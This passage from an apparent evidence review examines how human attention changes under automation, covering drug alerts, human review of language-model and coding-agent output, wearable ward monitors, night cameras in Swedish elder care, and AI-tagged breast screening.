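The medical students, by contrast, followed false alerts 64% of the time. Experience probably explains much of the difference. The typical clinician in New York received almost a thousand drug alerts a year, and nearly a third were repeats. The students saw one alert per patient, in a new system that the researchers had described as accurate. Working clinicians are unlikely to follow false alerts as often as the students did, but they may dismiss correct ones. The override records can't show whether these clinicians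 still assume that an order is safe when no alert appears.

### Supervising language models and AI agents

A rule-based alert gives a doctor one specific claim to check. Language models write whole passages, and AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, produce finished work. Several experiments published in 2026, mostly outside health care, tested how well people catch these systems' errors.

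Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026) recruited more than 420 people online to answer questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading long texts and detecting deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. On the questions where the model was least confident, some people answered unaided and others first saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This help raised accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model alone (37.7%).

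Nearly all the benefit came when the model's suggestions were correct, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. So people adopted correct answers but did not become clearly better at rejecting wrong ones.

Unlike the medical students, they didn't do worse when the advice was wrong. People got most of these hard questions wrong without help, so bad advice could not lower their scores much. Seeing two answers may also have encouraged them to compare. The accuracy figures don't show how much checking anyone did.

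An experiment with a coding agent is closer to the prescribing study. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with the agent's help. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it had a defect that made an automatic test fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but did not make the test fail. The researchers had warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

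Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a result. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

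A passed test may have reassured the programmers much as the lack of an alert reassured the students. But all the programmers used the agent, so the study can't show whether they would have found more defects in code from another source.

It was also hard to tell from participants' activity how carefully they were checking. Those who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished the two groups.

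In interviews before the experiment, one of 12 regular AI users described checking a system's work at first and stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. Others said that a visible mistake had made them careful again. The experiment suggests that this caution may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. If the pattern is real, it matters for care work, where staff may see hundreds of correct outputs between errors.

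The limited evidence from clinicians also suggests that their confidence is a poor indicator of whether they are right. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI they felt more confident and less burdened, even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial that found automation bias in physicians' diagnostic reasoning when they used a language model. A doctor who reviews an AI-drafted reply to a patient could have the same trouble, since nothing in the draft marks its errors.

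Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users of AI agents have to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions and judging whether those actions are safe, and that the agent produces material faster than they can review it. As a result, they argue, users start to approve requests without paying close attention. They also warn that long use of automation can erode the skills people need to notice its errors. Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, so it doesn't test how often these problems occur.

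Mitchell and colleagues recommend building deliberate pauses into the software, training staff to recognise fatigue and rotating the people who supervise. Earlier attempts to make people check more give some reason for doubt. Lyell and colleagues noted that training people, exposing them to automation failures and prompting them to verify had had little success by 2017. The coding experiment was slightly more encouraging. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown them how their earlier programs had performed. The improvement could have come from the feedback or from practice.

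## Wearable monitors on hospital wards

Nurses on general wards check each patient a few times a day, measuring breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and noting how alert the patient is. Each abnormal result adds points to an early warning score, which runs from 0 to 20 in the version that many English and Danish hospitals use. The score determines when the nurse should call a doctor and when the next check is due, although staff often do that check late.

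A patient can get much worse between rounds. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which surgical patients wore monitors whose readings the staff couldn't see. Nurses who checked every four hours missed more than 90% of the episodes in which a patient's oxygen saturation stayed below 90% for an hour.

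A wearable sensor, usually a patch on the chest or a band on the arm or wrist, takes readings during these gaps and sends them to the ward's computers every few minutes or more often. Some hospitals use alarms, while others switch them off because so many are false and ask nurses to look at a graph of the readings at fixed times.

With either method, someone still has to look. On the Dutch ward in *Three Years of Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring on the General Surgical Ward*, alarms appeared on the patient's wrist and on screens in the nurses' stations and lunchrooms, but not on the nurses' pagers. One nurse recalled a patient who had just come from intensive care with unstable breathing, and wished that someone else could monitor them, because nobody caring for several people can watch a screen all the time.

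### How much less nurses check monitored patients

In *Clinical Evaluation of a Real-Time Wearable System for Monitoring In-Hospital Ambulatory Patients*, Vollam, Roman and colleagues (2026) studied 144 patients with COVID-19 on three wards of a UK hospital in 2020 and 2021. Each patient wore sensors for part of their stay, and a screen at the nurses' station showed the readings in green, amber or red, without alarms. The researchers measured withdrawal directly by comparing the time between manual checks when patients were wearing the sensors and when they weren't.

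| Early warning score | Check due every | Median gap without sensors | Median gap with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 240 minutes | 187 minutes | 238 minutes |
| 3 or more | 60 minutes | 123 minutes | 139 minutes |
| All scores | – | 159 minutes | 198 minutes |

Nurses typically checked stable patients more often than the protocol required when the patients had no sensors. When these patients wore sensors, the typical gap between checks was almost exactly the four hours the protocol allowed. Nurses had withdrawn some attention, but the typical gap doesn't amount to complacency, because it still met the ward's standard. Patients with higher scores, however, already waited about twice as long as the protocol allowed for a nurse to return, and they waited slightly longer when they wore sensors.

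The true effect may be much smaller than these medians suggest. Nurses decided who wore the sensors and when, so the gaps partly reflect how ill the patients were at the time. After adjusting for this and for differences between patients, Vollam and colleagues found an increase of only 14.6 minutes. For a stable patient, this would mean about one fewer check every three days. The adjusted results also didn't clearly show that nurses cut back more on stable patients than on unstable ones.

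The pandemic gave nurses an unusually strong reason to skip a visit, because they had to put on protective equipment first. The study doesn't show what they did with the time they saved, or whether patients without sensors got any of it. The researchers saw no sign that longer gaps harmed patients, but they didn't measure safety directly.

### Replacing the routine checks

Nurses in the UK hospital lengthened the gaps between manual checks themselves, whereas a Dutch surgical ward cut manual checks by policy. *Remote Monitoring With a Reusable Device Upon Implementation on a Surgical Department* (Jerry, Bouwman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Dutch study, known as REQUEST. Nurses at first continued to check every patient by hand once a shift. After an evaluation month, an armband that measured heart rate, breathing and oxygen level became the main form of monitoring, and nurses did manual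 checks only when they saw a clinical reason.

Over 1,562 patient-days, nurses did 1,748 manual checks, 62.7% fewer than the 4,686 the researchers expected. The researchers estimated that this saved about ten minutes per patient per day. But the expected number assumes three checks a day for every patient, and the paper doesn't report how many checks nurses had done before. If they had done 80% of the required checks, the fall would be 53%.

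Thirty nurses also rated their workload on a nine-point scale. The average was 5.5 at the start, 3.9 midway and 4.6 at the end. The paper's abstract reports the fall to 3.9, but the final rating did not differ significantly from the first. Jerry and colleagues write that nurses were able to spend more time on direct care. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how nurses used the time.

Nurses on this ward also had to remember to look at the readings. In the first focus group, they were unsure how often to check and said little in the system prompted them. The ward then added three reviews a day to the nursing plan. This helped, although nurses were less consistent in the afternoon and some still forgot. Nurses rarely opened the software that showed trends in real time. The armband sent data every five minutes, but they still checked readings about three times a day, now usually on a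 screen instead of at the bedside. The armband didn't measure blood pressure or temperature, so with fewer bedside checks, nurses presumably took these less often than before.

The researchers also compared how well the two methods identified patients who were getting worse. The armband score had a sensitivity of 17%, against 12% for the manual score. The researchers don't explain what counted as deterioration, so these figures are hard to interpret. If the figures are roughly right, both scores missed most cases, and staff had to notice them in some other way. The study had no control group, and the armband's manufacturer supplied the devices.

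### Keeping the manual rounds

Another Dutch hospital kept its manual rounds, and nurses on one ward reported on the sensor readings less often over time. *Process Evaluation of a Wireless Wearable Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring Intervention* covers 358 patients on two wards, where nurses were supposed to write a short report on each patient's heart rate and breathing trends every shift. On the internal medicine ward, they wrote 76% of these reports in the first two months and 48% in the last two. On the surgical ward, the share fell from 76% to 71%, which could be due to chance.

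Nurses said in interviews that they easily forgot the trends on busy shifts, and that the morning round already gave them what they needed. For 246 of the 358 patients, the trends led to no further action. One nurse said the system seemed less useful when a patient's trends looked the same for three shifts in a row. It also didn't help that more than a quarter of the heart rate readings were invalid. The internal medicine ward put fewer patients on sensors as the study went on, so its nurses had less chance to get used to the system.

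The researchers advise against running both systems because nurses told them it increased their workload, though the study did not measure workload. When the hospital still required the round, the sensor was the extra task, and nurses under pressure dropped it. This is a counterexample to the idea that nurses will always trust a helper and neglect the patient.

An earlier study at the same hospital, *Feasibility of wireless continuous monitoring of vital signs without using alarms*, had more encouraging results. It followed 56 surgical patients whose sensors measured heart rate and breathing every minute. Nurses looked at the trends every four hours and still did one manual check a day. They recorded the trends in 80.5% of shifts and, according to the abstract, recognised all 17 deviating trends in time.

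This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The results text describes 13 deviating trends, not 17, and the paper doesn't define "in time". The 17 appear to be the trends that staff detected, and the paper describes no separate search for trends they missed. One patient's heart rate changed suddenly about a day before surgeons operated again and found an abdominal infection. The paper doesn't show whether an earlier operation would have been possible or better.

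The nurses in this study thought alarms were unnecessary as long as everyone assessed the trends as planned. The later results from the internal medicine ward suggest that a hospital can't count on staff to do this, and without alarms, they won't be alerted to a trend they haven't checked.

### What nurses report after three years

Most studies of wearable sensors cover only their first months on a ward. For *Three Years of Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring*, researchers interviewed four nurses with extra training in the device and held a focus group with six others, out of a nursing staff of 35. They also interviewed five patients. Nurses and patients felt safer with the sensors, and some nurses no longer dared to let patients sleep without them.

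The same study reported that some nurses looked only at the numbers, and that constant readings made small changes easier to overlook. It doesn't give the number of nurses, out of the ten interviewed, who reported either problem. No quotation in the paper illustrates these problems, so it is unclear whether nurses were describing themselves or their colleagues. The researchers acknowledge that they probably interviewed too few people to hear every important view.

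Interviews with ten nurses can show that a problem exists and suggest how it arises, but they can't show how common it is. The nurses' accounts also don't establish whether any patient was harmed.

They also described a good reason to check less. When the sensors were new, nurses went to the bedside for every alarm, even an obviously false one. Three years later, if the device showed that a patient had stopped breathing, the nurses first checked the oxygen level, the heart rate and whether the patient was lying on one side, which often made the device lose the breathing signal. A count of bedside visits would show a fall, although the nurses had become better at telling which alarms mattered.

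The wider research gives little evidence of how common these changes are. Van Zeist - de Jonge and colleagues reviewed nine studies, seven of them Dutch, which covered only 118 nurses in total. All nine mentioned earlier detection of deterioration as an advantage, and nurses in two feared having less contact with patients. The reviewers rated their confidence in all their main findings as low. The only study of long-term use was this same three-year study, so the review adds no independent evidence that nurses' attention changes over time.

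### What nurses notice on a round

Nurses have long worried about patients whose vital signs look normal. For *Experiences of current vital signs monitoring practices and views of wearable monitoring*, Areia, King and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 nurses and 15 patients on a UK surgical ward before it introduced wearables. One nurse described telling doctors that a patient wasn't right. They replied that the score was zero, so the patient was fine, but the patient then deteriorated. Another explained that taking a pulse by hand shows its strength as well as its rate.

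Patients also use the round to ask for things. One patient, who didn't like to keep pressing the call bell, told Areia and colleagues they would wait for the nurse to come round unless the problem was terrible. If the nurse no longer comes, a patient like this may not report a problem, and the sensor readings may still look normal.

Langkjaer, Bundgaard and colleagues (2022) saw this in practice when they spent 180 hours observing 32 nurses in six Danish hospitals for *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score*. A nurse taking a man's blood pressure after surgery asked how he was, learned that he had slept badly and was in pain, and offered him extra painkillers. The Dutch nurses who kept their manual rounds gave a longer list of what they looked for, including skin colour, sweating, breathlessness, confusion, problems with a drip and the help a patient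 would need after going home.

How much a ward loses by cutting rounds depends on who was doing them. Langkjaer and colleagues saw busy nurses delegate the measurements to students and healthcare assistants, which was routine on some wards. In one emergency department, nurses added the next check to a list of jobs for the student. A student can record the numbers correctly without recognising other signs that the patient is getting worse. On these wards, a sensor would replace a less experienced observer than the interviews with nurses suggest, although even a student might notice that a patient was frightened or in pain.

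A nurse at the bedside can also rely too much on the score. *Impact of PEWS on Perceived Quality of Care During Deterioration in Children* (Garza, Graetz and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 83 staff at two children's cancer hospitals, one in the United States and one in Guatemala. An intensive care practitioner at the American hospital said even experienced nurses, who knew better, had come to rely heavily on the score. But staff at both hospitals said the score helped nurses get doctors to take their concerns seriously.

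One solution is to include the nurse's concern in the score, as the children's hospitals do with staff and family concern. In some Danish hospitals, nurses can raise a patient's score by up to six points or lower it by up to four. Langkjaer and colleagues cite a randomised trial of the Danish version with 90,964 patients. Overall, it did as well as the standard score on deaths within 30 days, but deaths increased among surgical patients, so adding nurses' judgement is not automatically safer. Using that judgement also requires someone to have seen the patient recently, which is less likely if a sensor supplies the numbers.

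### Whether sensors make patients safer

The strongest evidence on patients comes from a trial by Khanna and colleagues on two surgical wards of an American hospital. Patients wore a monitor throughout. In alternating periods of about four weeks, staff either saw its readings and received alarms, or had the readings hidden except in an emergency. The trial analyzed 798 patients who were older or had a higher risk of heart problems. The typical patient spent 71 minutes of the first 48 hours with an oxygen saturation below 90% when staff could see the readings, compared with 104 minutes when they couldn't.

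Visible readings didn't significantly reduce the time patients spent with low blood pressure or a fast heart rate, or the number of emergency calls, transfers to intensive care or deaths. The last three were less common with visible readings, and the trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. The researchers had planned to compare how nurses responded, but the nurses hadn't recorded enough of what they did.

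Nurses did manual checks every four hours in both groups, so the trial shows what sensors add to regular rounds but can't show whether it is safe to give up the rounds. REQUEST cut the rounds but had no comparison group, so it can't show this either.

How well wearable monitors can warn of deterioration depends partly on how often patients deteriorate while their vital signs still look normal. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, the protocol for a new trial, cites a study in which 59% of patients had at least one abnormal vital sign in the hours before their heart or breathing stopped. Some of the others probably had abnormal signs that nobody measured but a sensor might have caught. The rest would have looked normal on a screen, so any warning would have had to come from the patient or from someone at the bedside.

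## Night cameras and sensors in elder care

Many older people in the Nordic countries have a carer check on them at night. The carer may only open the door, see that the person is safely in bed and leave. If someone has fallen, the visit can keep them from lying on the floor until morning, but it can also wake a person who was sleeping well. Most Swedish municipalities now have cameras that let someone look in remotely.

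### How a camera replaces a visit

*Välfärdsteknikens påverkan på kvalitet och resurseffektivitet* (2025), a report by Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare (Socialstyrelsen), examines night cameras in private homes in three municipalities. A municipal care manager decides whether a person needs supervision at night and whether a camera can provide it. People often need this supervision because they might fall or are anxious.

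The camera is off for most of the night. At an agreed time, someone switches it on for between a few seconds and a minute. If they can't see the older person, they may wait a while and look again. If the person still isn't visible, they alert the night patrol (home-care staff who drive between homes), who go to the house. In one of the three municipalities, the patrol checks the cameras on work phones. In another, the night staff of a nursing home do it, and the third pays an outside company.

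Nursing homes use similar equipment in different ways. *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* (Emilsson, Karlsson and Svensson, 2023) is a study of three homes in a sparsely populated Swedish municipality, where 44 of about 50 residents had a camera. *To Have One Extra Eye* (Rönning, Svanholm and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a Swedish home with 32 apartments, where sensors send alarms to the carers' phones.

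| | Cameras in private homes | Cameras in nursing homes | Sensors in a nursing home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks | Night patrol, nursing-home staff or an outside company | The carer on the unit, or a colleague on another unit | Carers, on the phones they carry |
| When they look | At agreed times | On night rounds and after a bed alarm | Mainly after an alarm |
| What leads to a visit | The person isn't visible, or the camera has failed | The picture shows that someone needs help, or the carer knows the resident often falls | The view looks worrying, or the resident stays too long in the bathroom |
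| What the equipment detects by itself | Nothing | Movement in or out of bed, through separate bed alarms | Events such as leaving the bed, long inactivity or a fall |

The cameras relay pictures, and a person, not AI, judges what is happening. The sensor system does more of the interpreting, but Rönning and colleagues describe it as sensors with alarm settings that staff choose for each resident, not as AI.

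Looking at someone through a camera counts as a check here, so a municipality can replace nearly all its night visits with camera checks without reducing the number of checks, though each one reveals less. With sensors, carers may not look at a resident at all until an alarm goes off, so they depend much more on the equipment to detect problems.

### Time and money saved

Socialstyrelsen chose municipalities where the cameras were in steady use, and all three used them more than the national average. Between November 2024 and April 2025, its investigators interviewed 59 staff, eight people who had a camera or an automatic medicine dispenser, and eight relatives. They also estimated savings from the municipalities' figures for 2024.

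| | Municipality A | Municipality B | Municipality C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with night supervision | 20 | 175 | 85 |
| Share with a camera | 55% | 38% | 31% |
| Camera checks per person per night | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Visits avoided per camera user per month | 29.9 | 44.4 | 42.0 |
| Staff hours saved per camera user per month | 15 | 37 | 25 |
| Yearly cost per person if all supervision were by visit (kronor) | 132,120 | 335,025 | 221,147 |
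| Yearly cost per person with the current mix (kronor) | 73,405 | 147,812 | 164,463 |

The time saved was about 30 minutes per avoided visit in A, 50 in B and 36 in C. Most of this was driving time, since the visits took only five to ten minutes. Night staff in one municipality said a single camera had saved them 160 kilometres of driving every night. For each avoided visit, the person receiving care lost a few minutes of a carer's presence, while the municipality gained half an hour or more of working time. A hospital ward would save much less time per avoided visit, because a nurse there only has to walk down a corridor.

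The cameras may also have allowed more frequent checks. The agency's totals for visit-only supervision imply 1.5 visits per person per night in B and C, fewer than the number of camera checks. Staff in two municipalities said they could supervise more closely with cameras, while care managers in the third saw no difference in the frequency of checks.

Socialstyrelsen warns that its estimates are too high. It assumed a camera always replaces a whole visit, although carers often have another task in the same home and must still make the trip. The agency also estimated the average distance from the shortest and longest journeys, which probably overstates the driving because most people live in built-up areas. It assumed two carers went on every night visit, and it left out start-up costs such as training.

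The table shows a 56% fall in cost per person for municipality B, which is also larger than it should be. Only 38% of the people there had cameras, so the cost should have fallen by at most 38%, even if the cameras were free and never led to a visit. The falls of 44% in A and 26% in C do not have this problem.

### Where the time went

According to the interviews, the municipalities most often used the saved time to provide more care with the same number of staff. One home-care worker said staff spent the time on other people and did not get it as time off. Carers usually worked at about the same pace as before. A calmer pace with no extra work was rare, although one carer in an area with very long distances described being less rushed and giving better care as a result. In a few places, staff had more people to look after and slightly more time for each.

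Municipalities said they had avoided hiring more people and had not cut existing posts. One interviewee said night staffing fell after the cameras arrived, but it was unclear whether the cameras were the reason.

Much of this probably counts as reallocation, since the extra care went to people whom the municipality had assessed as needing it. But if the municipality would otherwise have hired more carers, those people would have received the care anyway, and the cameras saved money instead of increasing care. Socialstyrelsen could not follow the hours closely enough to tell which happened. Staff in the same municipality disagreed about whether it would need several extra posts without the technology or less than one.

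Using the saved time this way also leaves less spare capacity when the cameras fail. In two of the three municipalities, staff said it was common for a camera to lose its connection, be unplugged or have its view blocked. All three had had failures affecting many or all of their cameras at once. The patrol then had to visit in person, usually without being able to call in more staff, and none of the municipalities had technical support in the evenings or at weekends.

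A planner in one municipality explained that these trips delayed visits to other people, including some who needed insulin. So a camera failure also affects people who don't have a camera. If a municipality keeps enough staff to do all the supervision in person, a failure does less damage, but the cameras also save less.

### Deciding whom to help first

In the nursing homes that Emilsson and colleagues studied, one carer usually worked alone on each unit at night. Some residents had bed alarms, which went off if they tried to get up but also if an arm or a blanket slipped over the edge. When several alarms sounded together, the carer had to choose a room without knowing which resident was in trouble. One carer explained that with the cameras, you could see that one alarm was only a blanket while another resident was out of bed, and run to her.

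Carers could also look at each other's cameras. If one was busy in a room, a colleague on another unit could check the remaining alarms and come over to help. The staff said residents got help faster as a result, but the researchers didn't measure response times.

Carers still relied on their knowledge of the residents. If someone was prone to falls and usually got up quickly, carers went straight to the room without looking at the picture. They did the same when the camera was slow to connect. Each unit had only one computer for viewing, in the staff room, so a carer elsewhere on the unit had to go there first. The cameras worked only if staff switched them on at the start of the night.

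Emilsson and colleagues conclude that staff no longer needed to go on observation rounds. According to the interviews, however, staff still did their regular night rounds but used the cameras instead of opening doors, and they still went into some rooms, especially when a resident was ill. The cameras therefore reduced room visits more clearly than they reduced checking.

In the care home that Rönning and colleagues studied, sensors replaced floor alarms, which had sometimes brought carers into the same room ten times in an hour. Now, when a carer's phone rings, they can look at an anonymised picture in heat colours or shades of grey. If a resident has gone to the bathroom, the carer may wait three or four minutes for them to come back before going to the apartment.

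Staff said this gave them more time for residents during the day. They could sit with one resident, or take someone who was worried for a walk, while monitoring the others by phone. Of the three studies, this one most clearly describes carers using freed attention to spend time with residents. But the evidence comes from interviews with 28 staff at one home, and nobody timed their work before and after the change.

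Carers had to check in to the sensor system when they entered an apartment, so that their movements wouldn't trigger an alarm, and check out when they left. If a carer forgot to check out, the alarm stayed off. One carer warned that this was easy to do when leaving to throw away rubbish. When no alert came to their phones, carers then couldn't tell whether the resident was safe or the alarm was off.

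The sensors also had blind spots. One man disappeared from view while busy with his refrigerator, and staff had to go and find him. Where the angle of a room could hide a fall, staff set the sensor to raise an alarm after a period without movement. This would catch some falls, but later than an alarm triggered by the fall itself.

### The harm a visit can do

Before the cameras, staff in the homes that Emilsson and colleagues studied usually woke residents at least three times a night. The doors were noisy, and carers' alarm phones could ring while they were in a room. Some residents couldn't get back to sleep, became anxious, and were tired or agitated the next day. Staff sometimes gave them sleeping pills or sedatives.

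People living at home had similar problems. Staff told Socialstyrelsen that a person woken by a visit might get up after the carers had left, and fall. Some people with dementia were frightened because they didn't know who had come into their home or why. People with cameras could also be frightened this way if a false alarm brought the patrol to the house. Some lay still and pretended to be asleep, and said afterwards that they had been terrified.

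An older person who sleeps badly because of night visits may benefit from fewer of them, even if nobody else gets the time. This is another reason to visit a monitored patient less, besides the usual argument on a short-staffed ward that someone else needs the time more.

But a camera also misses a good deal. Nursing-home staff described finding in the morning that a resident had vomited or was lying in faeces, which they hadn't been able to see on the screen. They also couldn't smell anything, feel whether someone had a fever or hear their breathing. Night staff in the municipalities worried that they could tell only that a person was in bed, not whether the person was well.

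Some people also want the visit for its own sake. Care managers described people who lay awake and anxious and needed someone to talk to or hold their hand. Even a short visit could matter a great deal to those with little other contact. A camera can make such a person feel worse, particularly if dementia makes its purpose hard to understand. In both settings, staff had found that people had covered the lens with a cap or something else.

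Whether a camera check is better than a visit depends on what the visit is for. If a carer visits at midnight and at four in the morning, a person who falls at a random time in between will wait two hours on average for help. If someone instead checks a camera at midnight, two and four, the average wait falls to one hour, and nobody has to wake up. For a person at risk of falling who sleeps lightly and gets help every morning, this is probably better than the visits. For someone who often soils the bed, extra camera checks do little good, because the camera can't show that the bed is soiled.

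A person's needs also change. Staff in all three municipalities offered cameras to people with dementia, and said that a camera could work well for a time and then begin to distress them or no longer give them the help they needed. Home-care workers who visit for other reasons may notice this. The risk is greatest for people whose only service is the camera, because they have no regular contact with staff. Care managers formally reviewed their decisions only every year or two, though relatives sometimes reported that someone had got worse.

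Socialstyrelsen concludes that offering both cameras and visits has more potential than relying on visits alone, provided that people can choose between them. But all three municipalities offered the camera first, and a person who preferred a visit had very little chance of getting one, because the care manager had to identify a need that the camera couldn't meet. Letting more people choose would reduce the savings, but it would help keep visits for those who benefit from them.

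### Evidence on outcomes

None of the three studies measured whether people slept longer, fell less often or spent less time on the floor after a fall. Emilsson and colleagues list lower sedative use among the benefits, but they base this on what 16 staff said roughly six months after the cameras arrived. The manager also thought residents used fewer incontinence pads, but the paper gives no figures for either change. Rönning and colleagues report that the sensors may help prevent falls, but they did not count falls before and after.

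Staff are a useful source on how the work changed, but they may judge the effects on residents too favourably because the equipment also makes their own nights easier. Neither nursing-home study interviewed residents. Socialstyrelsen interviewed people who used the technology and their relatives, but only four of the 16 interviews were mainly about night cameras. The municipalities helped find the participants, who had to be able to manage a telephone interview. People with advanced dementia, who may have the most trouble with a camera, were therefore unlikely to take part.

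Socialstyrelsen summarises a 2021 systematic review of cameras, sensors and alarms used to supervise older people at night. The review found only limited support for their advantages over traditional care. Rönning and colleagues also describe earlier results as mixed, with some studies suggesting that the systems are not necessarily better than standard care.

The cameras may still have benefits despite the limited evidence. People plausibly sleep better when nobody opens the door, but the effect on safety is harder to guess. Cameras allow more frequent checks, which should shorten the wait after a fall, but illness may go unnoticed for longer. To find out which effect matters more, researchers would need to compare similar people checked by camera and by visits, recording how long those who fell waited for help and how often morning staff found someone ill or lying in a soiled bed.

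## Breast screening: time spent on scans the AI calls normal

Breast screening offers a better test than the studies of ward sensors and night cameras, which couldn't show whether people came to harm because staff checked on them less. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI, then counted the cancers diagnosed over the next two years.

Screening programmes regularly invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently (double reading). If either sees something suspicious, radiologists usually discuss the scan at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In Norway in 2024, 7.2% of scans went to a consensus meeting, 3.2% led to a recall and 0.63% led to a cancer diagnosis (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind,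 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms*). Radiologists therefore spend most of their reading time on scans of healthy women. Norway, like Europe generally, has too few radiologists.

AI can change double reading in two ways. It can label scans as normal or suspicious while two radiologists still read them all, so any time saved comes from faster reading. Or a screening programme can use the AI's risk score to send low-risk scans to one radiologist instead of two. With labels, each radiologist decides how much less time to spend on scans the AI calls normal, whereas with risk scores the programme decides this in advance.

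### The German study

German screening sites kept double reading and added AI labels. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists could read each scan in their usual software or in a viewer with AI from the German company Vara, which took part in the study. The AI group was the 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read in the AI viewer.

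The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the rest unlabelled. Radiologists could see the normal tag in their list of scans to read. In the AI group, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

These figures depend on a large statistical correction, because the radiologists chose which software to use for each scan. Some used the AI viewer to read the scans tagged normal, which it could list one after another for faster reading, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The control group therefore had a larger share of difficult scans. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the results to make the two groups comparable. Before this correction, the recall rate was higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 against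 38.4 in the control group.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, 30 seconds on scans without a label, and 99 seconds on the highly suspicious scans covered by what the researchers call a safety net.

### How the safety net works

The safety net checks the radiologist's reading afterwards, much as some clinic software checks a clinician's own notes. The radiologist first reads the scan without any marks from the AI. If the radiologist judges it unsuspicious but the AI has rated it highly suspicious, an alert shows the area the AI flagged. The radiologist then looks again and accepts or rejects the suggestion, which helps explain the 99 seconds.

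In the AI group, 3,959 scans were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net. Radiologists had judged 2,233 of them unsuspicious, so they received an alert for each. They changed their minds about 1,077 of these, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts. Of these cancers, 142 were invasive.

Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is probably too strong, since each scan had a second reader who might have caught some of them. The study also doesn't yet show how many women with cancer had an alert that radiologists rejected.

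The alert comes after the first reading, so it can't draw the radiologist's eye to the wrong place during that reading. But a radiologist who expects the software to catch mistakes might search less carefully, and the study didn't measure this.

### Cancers behind a normal tag

If the normal tag made radiologists careless, we would expect them to have questioned scans with the tag less often or found fewer of the cancers in them. The AI also assessed the control group's scans, so the study's counts allow a rough comparison.

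| Scans the AI tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Woman recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 scans | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists in the AI group questioned scans tagged normal about as often as those in the control group, but found cancer in them only a little over half as often. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. They may have looked less carefully and so questioned the wrong scans. But the difference could also come from the choice of software, since a radiologist who noticed something odd may have switched to the usual viewer to examine it. With only 45 cancers in total, chance could also explain much of the difference. Even if the tag caused radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the safety net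 probably helped them find many more.

Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged normal (the average is much higher than the median because a few scans took far longer). At that rate, reading all 154,891 scans twice would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours for each of the 20 cancers found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these scans, the AI group's detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than the control group's instead of 17.6% higher, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower. The residual risk of a scan tagged normal is still unclear because the study hadn't followed the women long enough to count cancers diagnosed later.

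### Do radiologists speed up because of the AI?

The gap between 16 and 30 seconds doesn't by itself show that radiologists are withdrawing attention, because the scans AI tags as normal are generally easier and would probably be read faster even without it. Eisemann and colleagues couldn't measure reading times in the control group, so we need studies that timed radiologists both with and without AI.

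Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital as they read 18,680 chest X-rays over four months. The radiologists could see the AI's results in two of those months. When the AI found nothing abnormal, their average reading time fell from 13.1 seconds without its results to 10.8 with them. When it found something, the time barely changed, from 18.4 seconds without its results to 18.6 with them.

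Even without seeing the AI's results, radiologists read the X-rays the AI classified as clear 5.3 seconds faster than the others. The gap widened to 7.8 seconds when they could see the results, so about two-thirds of it reflected easier images. If the same were true in Germany, the tag would account for only four or five of the 14 seconds. This is a rough guess based on a different kind of scan, and the true effect could be smaller. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists may have chosen easier X-rays when they could see the AI's scores.

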